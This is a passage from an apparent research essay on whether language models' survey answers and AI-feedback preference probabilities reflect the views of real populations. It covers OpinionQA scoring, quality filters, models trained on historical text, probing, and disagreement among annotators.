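| 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed early in training, then stayed |
| 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Much reduced |
| 106,000 | Qwen and either of the others | Did not close |
| More than 630,000 (other developers) | Llama and Gemma | Still large |

The other developers' method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too. Even so, training on tens of thousands of people's comparisons did not make these reward models independent of their starting models. These tests concern one-word answers to very broad questions, so they don't show how often a Llama model and a Gemma model would disagree about which of two explanations of how to remove a wine stain is better.

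### Whether different text explains the gap

Llama and Gemma may have learned from different writers. Meta and Google each collected and filtered their own text and have not published it, so outsiders can't compare the two collections. If Meta's contained more political essays and Google's more advice columns, each model could accurately represent the preferences of its own writers.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives this explanation some support. It compared the political stances in training text with the stances models expressed on policy issues. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was 0.91 for the OLMo 3 base model. This doesn't prove that the text caused the stances, but it is what we would expect if the models' stances reflected the mix of authors in their training text. Models from different families also leaned in the same direction, and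 filtering seemed mainly to change how strongly they leaned on some issues.

This explanation keeps the idea that a base model's judgments reflect the opinions of the people who wrote its training text, but it makes the idea less useful. Llama's judgments would reflect the writers whose text got through Meta's filters, weighted by how much of it got through. Nobody chose those writers to represent any larger population. A developer who switched from Llama to Gemma would be switching to a different group of writers without knowing how the two groups differed.

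The training text may not fully determine a model's preferences, either. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the documents. Two studies compared such runs, though neither measured values. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the runs diverged during training. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. The runs agreed less reliably on content words, such as "love" and "freedom", than on function words, such as "the". *PolyPythias* (2025), by contrast, reports that training followed a highly consistent course, apart from a few outliers, across 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters.

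The gap between Llama and Gemma is unlikely to be random variation, because Christian and colleagues found it across several versions and sizes of each family. The remaining explanations are the training text and the training recipe. Someone would have to train models of the same design on each company's text to separate the two.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all seven base models it examined distinguished language about each of five moral categories, though sometimes only weakly. Post-training altered these distinctions but did not create them. Base models therefore seem to share a set of moral concepts and differ in how much weight they give each one. Human groups differ in the same way, so two models can differ in emphasis even if one or both represent a group of people.

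### Right about each answer, wrong about the person

The other argument applies even to a model that correctly reproduces the share of people who give each answer. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. Given each question in a separate prompt, the model assigns yes a probability of 0.5.

| Answers | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
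| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

The model matches the population exactly on each question taken separately. But a quarter of its simulated people say yes and then no, and another quarter say no and then yes, though no real person gives either pair of answers. With ten such questions, only 2 in every 1,024 simulated questionnaires would match a real one.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) contains a version of this example with real data. The paper tested language models against several simple methods of producing artificial respondents. One method drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Of the simple methods, it reproduced the distributions best and the correlations between answers worst.

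The author mixture predicts this failure, and also how to avoid it. Two answers from one author share the same hidden state z, so the probability of the pair is

p(u₁, u₂) = Σ p(u₁ | z) p(u₂ | z) p(z).

Separate prompts average over the authors once for each question, so multiplying the averages ignores the correlation between an author's two answers. Suppose the householders, cleaners and chemists each choose the short answer about bicycle chains as often as about wine stains. Then 34% of them choose the short answer both times, but separate prompts give 0.445 × 0.445, or 20%.

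### World Values Survey correlations

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the relationships between answers in the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious values. A marginal distribution is the spread of answers to one question on its own. The researchers compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small post-trained model, answer for each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One, persona prompting, described the group in the prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, used versions of the model that its developers had trained on posts by members of each group, from forums such as one where people ask Germans questions.

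Each version answered 193 questions 500 times. OpinionGPT matched the real distributions more closely than the unprompted model for all ten groups, and more closely than persona prompting for eight. Williams and colleagues then averaged each group's answers to each question and calculated, for every pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They correlated this pattern with the human pattern, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

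| Source of answers | Match across questions | Match across 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Human averages, shuffled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method that did better on single questions did worse on the relationships between questions, and both methods were far from the human pattern. A researcher who checked only the marginal distributions would have missed this.

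The correlations come from ten group averages, so they don't show that simulated individuals give incoherent answers. Separate prompts can't explain the result, because drawing answers independently doesn't change a group's average. The models must have misrepresented how the groups differ, for example by exaggerating the gap between conservatives and liberals on one topic and shrinking it on another. The study is good evidence that a small post-trained model failed to represent these groups, but it doesn't show how well a large base model would represent them.

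### Asking one simulated person several questions

A researcher who wants coherent individuals can show the model its earlier answers. In the yes-or-no example, an ideal model that has just written "yes" would give "yes" a probability of 1 on the second question, so it would no longer produce the impossible respondents.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026) tested this in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* with models they had trained on survey data. They measured coherence with Cronbach's alpha, which is about 0 when a person's answers to related questions are unconnected and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together. On a European survey of values, in countries left out of training, the alpha of one model that answered each question separately differed from the human alpha by 0.49 on average. When the model was given its earlier answers, the difference fell to 0.09, but its answers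 to individual questions became less accurate in 11 of 12 tests.

Huang and colleagues fixed this by generating complete questionnaires and then reweighting them. If 60 simulated people answered yes twice and 40 answered no twice, but the true split was even, each of the 60 would get a weight of 5/6 and each of the 40 a weight of 5/4. This corrects the shares without creating anyone who says yes and then no.

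Base models can also keep a simulated person fairly consistent without training on surveys. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had models answer "Tell me about yourself" at length, matched the life stories to real respondents, and asked base versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B survey questions one after another. On one survey, the simulated people's answers had an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.65 to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for real people's. The simulated people matched real ones less closely on the correlations between answers. On each of three surveys, even the best set-up's correlations were 1.3 to 2.1 times as far from the human ones as those in one half of the human sample were from those in the other.

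Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reran Argyle and colleagues' test of linked survey answers in 66 defensible configurations. Agreement with human associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate study of two psychological scales, the human correlation was 0.26, while GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Noise is a likelier explanation for this variation than for the variation in the rerun, because the study had only 85 participants and two halves of the human sample often disagreed by as much as the models did.

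### Too much consistency

Simulated people can also be more consistent than real ones, most of whom form many of their opinions issue by issue. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent post-trained models descriptions of Americans that included their party and ideology. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real respondents. They mostly followed the party line, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did among real respondents.

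*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports the same tendency in psychological questionnaires. The typical correlation between two items was 0.36 for text-generating models and 0.22 for people.

Raising the temperature weakens these correlations, but only by making each simulated person answer more randomly. When Bang and colleagues applied this and other common remedies to one model, its simulated people repeated their answers only 33% to 59% as reliably as real respondents did after ten days. It worked better to give each simulated person a few stable views that differ from their party's and then adjust the answers to match published survey totals. This brought the correlations and the reliability much closer to human levels, though not all the way.

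Some prompts do produce a realistic structure of values. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found that correlations between a model's values closely matched human ones with a prompting strategy they call value anchoring, but not with every prompt. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found a close match in every model it tested when the prompts told each simulated person what to value. The match was closest when the mix of values followed human data, so people had supplied part of the structure. These results suggest a model can imitate a coherent public, but don't show that it does so without such help.

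A defender of the population view can also question the standard, since an opinion poll's average can represent voters without matching any one of them. A preference probability for one pair of answers is like the result for one poll question. It can be right about the share of people who prefer A even if the model would combine verdicts on different pairs badly. The argument from joint patterns is stronger when someone treats many verdicts as the opinions of one judge, or of a simulated panel whose members each have their own tastes.

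### Preferences that depend on the form of the question

If a preference a model expresses belongs to a group, it should stay the same when a researcher makes small changes to how it is measured. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this in five leading post-trained models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper studied cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's values match those of a particular culture.

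They first gave the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. A study could therefore match a model to a different culture by changing how it presents the questions.

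Next, the models judged pairs of job application letters that presented the same application in two cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did having them rate each letter separately instead of comparing two, a choice that anyone who collects AI feedback has to make.

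Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. Another country's average answers were therefore usually a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

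Their last experiment revisited a finding by other researchers that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o ranked countries this way when it had to favour one side, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. A judge that can answer only "1" or "2" has no neutral option either, so it may give a preference probability of 0.6 even when it would have called the answers equally good if allowed.

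Some of this instability is consistent with the idea that models represent people. Khan and colleagues also found that preferences changed when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They regard these roles as equivalent, but real managers and applicants may well want different things from a letter. In human populations, as in models, a few of a culture's values were a poor guide to the rest. People's survey answers also depend on the wording and order of the options.

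Forced-choice questions may also hide some of what a model has learned. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou found stronger cultural alignment when models could answer more freely, although reordering the options still produced inconsistent answers. Khan and colleagues accept that measurements of cultural alignment may be reliable in narrower settings.

The effect of reversing a list of options remains hard to explain under any of the other views. Unlike a heading about solvents, the order of the options gives a model almost no evidence about the author, and none about which answer is better. Khan and colleagues tested no base models, but the census experiment did, and no population of writers could explain the near-even split it found on recent births.

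## Who wrote the training text, and whose survey answers the model resembles

A base model learns from documents, and some people write far more of them than others. Suppose 10% of people write half of all the text comparing stain removers, and only they prefer answer A, the one-line tip. A model that matches the text perfectly gives A a preference probability of 0.5, although only 10% of people prefer it.

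In this example, each prolific writer produces nine times as much text as each of the others. Three quantities determine how much a group contributes to the training text:

contribution = number of people × documents per person × share of those documents that the developer keeps.

Pollsters correct for a similar imbalance by giving more weight to respondents from groups that rarely answer. This requires knowing who the respondents are, and a developer seldom knows who wrote a web page. Even if developers did know, weighting could not recover the views of people who write nothing.

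*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, an open copy of the collection that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It found that 1% of the collection's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and that the largest suppliers were British and American news organisations. OpenAI had built the original by following links in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users in effect chose the text. In 2016, 71% of them were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. These figures show that the text was far from a cross-section of the public, but not how many people wrote it, since a news website has many authors.

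### What quality filters keep

Developers usually run web pages through a quality filter before training. GPT-3's filter was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The more a page resembled the favoured sources, the more likely it was to enter the training text.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The writers were all students writing for similar publications, and each school's location roughly indicated their background. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held fixed, doubling an area's home values raised the average score by one percentage point, and a fully rural county scored about seven points lower than a fully urban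 one. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter made a larger difference. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by five points. People often state preferences in the first person ("I found the second one easier to follow"), so a filter like this may discard some writing that could teach a model who prefers what. The scores were also a poor measure of accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

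In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to adults. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the owner, about three quarters of which belonged to organisations, and tested ten filters on one other page from each site. When their version of GPT-3's filter discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 18% of pages from sites about cleaning and similar services. When it kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it retained 38% of news correspondents' pages and 22% of pages from sites about universities and research.

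The filters tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak. One English-detection program was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page if its site was associated with Eastern Asia rather than Northern Europe. Some of the discarded pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the program failed to recognise as part of an English text. But a page's topic usually affected its score more than its owner's location did.

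A filter that favors some groups of authors distorts a preference probability only when the groups that gain weight disagree with those that lose it. In the wine stain example, suppose a filter keeps 20% of chemists' documents, 10% of householders' and 5% of professional cleaners'. The chemists' weight rises from 0.25 to 0.47 and the cleaners' falls from 0.35 to 0.16, but the preference for A barely moves, from 0.445 to 0.444, because chemists and cleaners both mostly choose B and the householders' weight changes little.

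Lucy and colleagues studied web pages from 2020 to mid-2023 and tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine several. They also note that the makers of leading commercial models seldom document their filters well enough for anyone to repeat the analysis. Later web text includes more writing by chatbots, which doesn't fit into a count of people. If one chatbot wrote a tenth of all comparisons of stain removers, its habits would influence the model as much as an equal number of human-written comparisons would, even if no human shared those habits.

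### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on historical documents offer a cleaner test of whether a model picks up the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text, because no modern writer should have contributed. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English text published between 1700 and 1913. As intended, the model assigned increasingly low probability to descriptions of events after 1913, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable change.

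A narrow group of people wrote this text. Books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.7% of the tokens. Court proceedings, which include testimony from people who would never have published a book, supplied 0.07%. The model may represent the views educated authors held in 1913 fairly well but represent what most people thought poorly.

The evidence on attitudes comes mainly from a smaller project in Polish. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. The largest model, at 349 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, but it had clearly learned the world its sources described. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

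It had also learned some of their prejudices. When Kocur supplied the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model less than a third the size of the largest continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory population figures. The phrase makes such writing likely, so Kocur also tried 2,577 prompts that named no group. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations (12%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced.

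Three passages are too few to give a reliable rate, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about seven times the lower end. Ratings of a similar set of passages by five modern language models didn't settle the rate either, because the highest rate of prejudice among them was 6.3 times the lowest. Even a precise rate would describe the periodicals and not the Polish public, for whom no opinion polls from the period exist. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reproduce attitudes found in its training text, but not that it reproduces how common they were among the population.

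A somewhat later cutoff brings the text closer to the first modern polls, which began in the 1930s. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* family includes a model trained on English text from before 1931 and a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of computation. A researcher could put questions from early polls to both models and see whether the pre-1931 model's answers are closer to the public's. The comparison would need care because some later text must have entered that model's training data. Luo and colleagues note that it correctly identifies the US president in 1936.

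*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating a historical model as a person sampled from a past population. Only some people could write and publish, and libraries preserved only part of what they published. *Chronologic* (2026) instead asks models to answer like a particular kind of writer, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". This target is more attainable because fashion writers left plenty of text to train on, unlike most of their readers, who left none.

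### Scoring a model against an opinion poll

Researchers who can't identify who wrote a model's training text can instead ask the model survey questions and look for the people whose answers it resembles. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

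Each question appeared with lettered options. They rescaled the probabilities of the letters, as researchers do to get a preference probability, and then scored how close the model's distribution was to the human one:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1).

N is the number of options, excluding refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability of 0.1 by one option adds 0.1 to W, and moving it by two options adds 0.2. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Unlike a simple count of matching answers, the score reflects that "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is.

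Suppose a question has three options, "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", which 50%, 30% and 20% of the public choose. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model's probabilities | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Correcting the model that has the public's opinions backwards requires moving 30% of its probability two places, which gives W = 0.6 and a score of 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. The model that puts all its probability on the public's most common answer scores lower. A model with no information about the question that splits its probability evenly scores 0.85, so a score that looks high may mean very little.

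### Which groups the models resembled

None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave similar answers, which were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the answers were similar because the models had all been trained on text from similar pools of internet writers.

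The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, which roughly fits the young and mostly college-educated annotators OpenAI had hired. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, like the last model in the table. All the models, base and post-trained, were poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

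Naming a group in the prompt made most models' answers somewhat more like that group's. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, using the most successful of three prompt formats each time. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups a model had matched poorly were still matched less well than the others.

The base models' resemblance to poorer Americans is puzzling. The research on filters suggests that web text over-represents wealthier, better-educated and more urban writers. If a base model's survey answers reflected the views of the people who wrote its training text, the model should have resembled those groups instead.

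### High scores for divided groups

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on who wrote the training text. In their census experiment, the base models' answers were close to uniform once averaging had removed the preference for the letter "A". When the researchers repeated the analysis with the polls behind OpinionQA, the models' answers most closely matched those of whichever groups were most evenly divided.

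If a model always gives each option in the three-option question a third of the probability, it scores 0.95 for a group whose answers divide 40%, 30% and 30%, and 0.625 for a group whose answers divide 80%, 15% and 5%. A researcher might conclude that the model represents the first group, even though the model has learned nothing about either group.

Among the income, ideology and religion groups in the polls, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the answers closest to an even split. Among the age and marital groups, people over 65 and the widowed gave the answers furthest from an even split. A respondent choosing at random would therefore have shown the same apparent sympathies as the base models.

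Santurkar and colleagues also changed the order of the options and reported that their results held. That doesn't answer the objection, because averaging over orders removes a model's preference for the option labeled "A" but leaves the advantage of groups whose answers are divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern before and after averaging, except in three post-trained Llama models, which fit it only after averaging.

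Post-training didn't solve the problem in the census experiment either. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question than the base models' did, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which did best, had only 6 of its 25 answers closer to the census.

A near-even average doesn't prove that a model has no information about a question, though. Suppose a model's knowledge favours "yes" over "no" with log odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, while its preference for the letter "A" adds log odds of 3 to whichever option comes first. It then gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 when "yes" is A and 0.12 when "yes" is B. The average is 0.55, which is close to even, but averaging the log odds would recover the 0.73. The letter bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, so it could explain some of their near-even answers,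 but it is a less convincing explanation for the larger models.

### Comparisons between countries

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, applies OpinionQA's approach to questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Durmus and colleagues compared Anthropic's model Claude with the populations of many countries (as recounted by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*). Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reanalysed the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA with other models and found that scores again followed how evenly divided each country's answers were.

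To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average answers of all 66 countries in their data matched each country's answers, and used this as a reference point. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, compared with 0.786 for Egypt. But the international average matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Chileans' answers were close to the average, so Chile's high score was no sign that the model resembled Chileans in particular.

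They also found that translation usually did help. It improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, including some where the prompt already named the country or gave examples of its answers. Unlike in the earlier work, the models wrote out a percentage for each option, so the result didn't depend on the probabilities of the answer letters. All of these models were post-trained, and a base model may not be able to follow an instruction to write out percentages.

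### Fine-tuning on survey data

If base models that seem to answer surveys at random improve a lot after a small change in how they answer, they had probably already learned something about public opinion. To test how much base models could improve, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four of them on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 questions from Pew polls. For each question and group, the training target was the full distribution of answers, such as 40% for A and 35% for B, so training rewarded the model for matching the less common answers as well as the most common one.

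They then tested the models on the contentious questions in OpinionQA, which were not in the training data. The table gives the average distance W between the predicted and actual answers, where lower is better:

| Source of the prediction | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between the options | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Base model, group named in a question and answer | 0.173 | 0.138 |
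| Base model, told to answer as a group member | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| Model after training on survey data | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| Fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The fresh sample shows how close a prediction could reasonably get. Before the extra training, Llama 2 7B had covered only 3% of the distance from an even split to this limit, about what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would expect. Llama 3 70B had covered 27%, so the larger base model's predictions contained some information about the groups' opinions. But with a different way of naming the group, the same model did worse than an even split. After the extra training, Llama 2 7B had covered 49% of the distance and Llama 3 70B had covered 57%.

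Suh and colleagues also checked whether naming a group made the predictions fit that group in particular. Among real people, survey answers differ more as the gap in education widens. When the researchers varied the education level in the prompt, the predictions of the base version of Llama 2 7B did not follow this pattern. After training they did, even for four education groups missing from the training data.

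This success with new questions and groups suggests that the model already had some relevant knowledge, which the training taught it to express. The three smaller models also achieved about three quarters of their improvement with only a quarter of the survey data. But thousands of survey results contain a lot of information, so some of the gain must come from learning new facts about public opinion. A model trained this way is also no longer a base model, and its judgments reflect a representative sample because Pew recruited one.

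### Opinions that the output leaves out

Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out what information it already contained. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a 2026 conference paper by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, used probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes' predictions for 22 demographic groups were 52% to 66% closer to the real answers than the models' own outputs. The probes did about as well as fine-tuning, with roughly a three-hundredth of the computation.

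The knowledge appeared in the middle layers of the network. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the loss to the final step, called the unembedding, which converts the network's internal state into a probability for each token. They also found features that corresponded to particular demographic groups. Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's answers towards or away from the corresponding group's, so the model was using the information to some extent.

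A probe normally has to learn from examples of the right answers, so some of its accuracy may come from those examples. Still, the result is a good reason not to equate near-random survey answers with ignorance. It also matters for AI feedback, because a preference probability comes from the tokens "1" and "2" after the same final step. A base model might contain quite accurate information about which answer householders, cleaners and chemists would each prefer, yet produce a preference probability that matches none of them.

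Even with better access to this information, a researcher would still have to choose whose preference to use as a label and specify that group for the probe, just as Suh and colleagues had to name a group in the prompt. A researcher who wants the preferences of American adults can ask for them or weight the groups by their share of the population, but the training text doesn't determine that choice.

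## Whether its uncertainty matches disagreement among annotators

Opinion polls record what people think about public questions, but a model that supplies AI feedback replaces annotators who judge particular answers. Its probabilities therefore need checking against annotators' labels too. If a preference probability reflects the spread of opinion, about 60% of annotators should choose answer A when the model gives it a probability of 0.6. But annotators disagree for several reasons, only some of which involve preferences.

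### Why annotators disagree

For decades, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as error and removed it by majority vote. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe how this changed. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagree systematically about whether one sentence follows from another, a task many had considered objective. In 2022, Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between readers, as opposed to misclicks and misread instructions.

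Both kinds of disagreement occur in preference data. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, so legitimate disagreement affected more than a fifth of all examples. Most large public datasets don't show this disagreement, because they store one annotator's label for each comparison or merge several labels into one.

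Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the causes more finely. They treat the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as the outcome of five influences:

label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ).

- μⱼ is the reading of the item that annotators share, and δᵢⱼ is the difference between that reading and annotator i's own. Two people may set different thresholds for whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each will apply the same threshold again next week.
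- βⱼ is the item's ambiguity. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and without context nobody can be sure.
- ρᵢ is an annotator's general tendency, such as a habit of missing sarcasm.
- σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary slip caused by tiredness or distraction.

Differences in values enter through δ. The other terms can make two people with identical values give different labels.

To estimate these influences, Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained each decision. Two months later, they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The estimates imply that a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. Annotators rarely rejected their own earlier labels, and the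 odds of doing so were about a third lower on ambiguous items. On those items, annotators seem to have disagreed more with one another than with their own earlier judgments. However, the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items, so both results may partly follow from how those items were chosen.

Disagreements can also be slight. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying, and 68.7% of the label pairs that disagreed were only one level apart. A forced choice between two answers doesn't record how slight a disagreement is. If one annotator finds A slightly clearer and another finds B slightly clearer, they give opposite labels, just as two people with opposed values might.

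### How much demographics explain

Groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their choice. Suppose half of the annotators are women and half are men, and 60% of the women but only 40% of the men prefer answer A. Someone who guesses each annotator's choice from their sex will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing blindly. Sex accounts for 4% of the variance in the labels. In the wine stain example, occupation accounts for 56%, because the invented householders, cleaners and chemists have unusually distinct tastes.

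Real preferences between chatbot answers look more like the case of the men and women. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers expressed opposite values, either traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. These are the main dimensions of cultural variation in the World Values Survey, yet preferences along both varied widely within every country and not significantly between countries.

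*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Orlikowski and colleagues, who showed that annotators' demographic groups do not fully explain the differences between individuals. Inferring a person's label from their group's average is an example of the ecological fallacy.

This makes it hard to interpret a model's resemblance to a demographic group. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), labels from a small Llama model were closest to those of men, people aged 30 to 50 and people from the Indian cultural sphere. Labels from a small Qwen model were closest to those of men, people aged 18 to 30 and people from Arab cultures. The models' names don't show whether they were base or post-trained. In either case, the similarity between a model's labels and a group's would reveal little about whose judgment the model had learned if the group's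 members often disagreed.

Few preference datasets can show how people divide over the same answers, since that requires several people to judge them. Zhang and colleagues compare two well-known datasets with their own, Community Alignment:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
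| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM can show that people from different backgrounds tend to prefer different kinds of answer, but not how 10 people would split over one pair of answers. DICES, another dataset, does have several annotators for each conversation, but they rated safety instead of choosing the answer they preferred.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which answers annotators see. When models wrote four answers to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers together, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. Suppose someone grieving asks for comfort and both candidate answers are secular. Religious and secular annotators may agree on which is better, and their labels won't show that they would have disagreed about an answer that discussed faith.

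### What a 60% judgment can mean

A preference probability of 0.6 for answer A is compatible with three situations:

- **A divided population.** 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.
- **Torn individuals.** Everyone finds the answers almost equally good and would choose A on 60% of occasions.
- **An uninformed model.** Everyone prefers the same answer, but the model can't tell which.

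Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to compare the answers, then asks them again after they have forgotten their first choice. The expected results are:

| Situation | A both times | B both times | Changed their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Torn individuals | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| Uninformed model, everyone prefers A | 100 | 0 | 0 |

One round of labels is enough to detect the uninformed model, because all 100 people choose A instead of about 60. A second round, like the one in VariErr, is needed to distinguish a divided population from torn individuals. Asking people how confident they are takes less work and could substitute for the second round, since torn individuals should report low confidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected a confidence score and an explanation with every label, though its annotators judged whether a sentence followed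 from a text or an image, not which answer they preferred.

Even one round of annotation requires many annotators. If 60% of the population prefers A, the share preferring A in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and all five will choose A about 8% of the time. With 100 annotators, the standard error falls to 5 points. ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence-inference questions, has 100 labels for each item. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares these labels with the token probabilities of seven reasoning models. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per pair.

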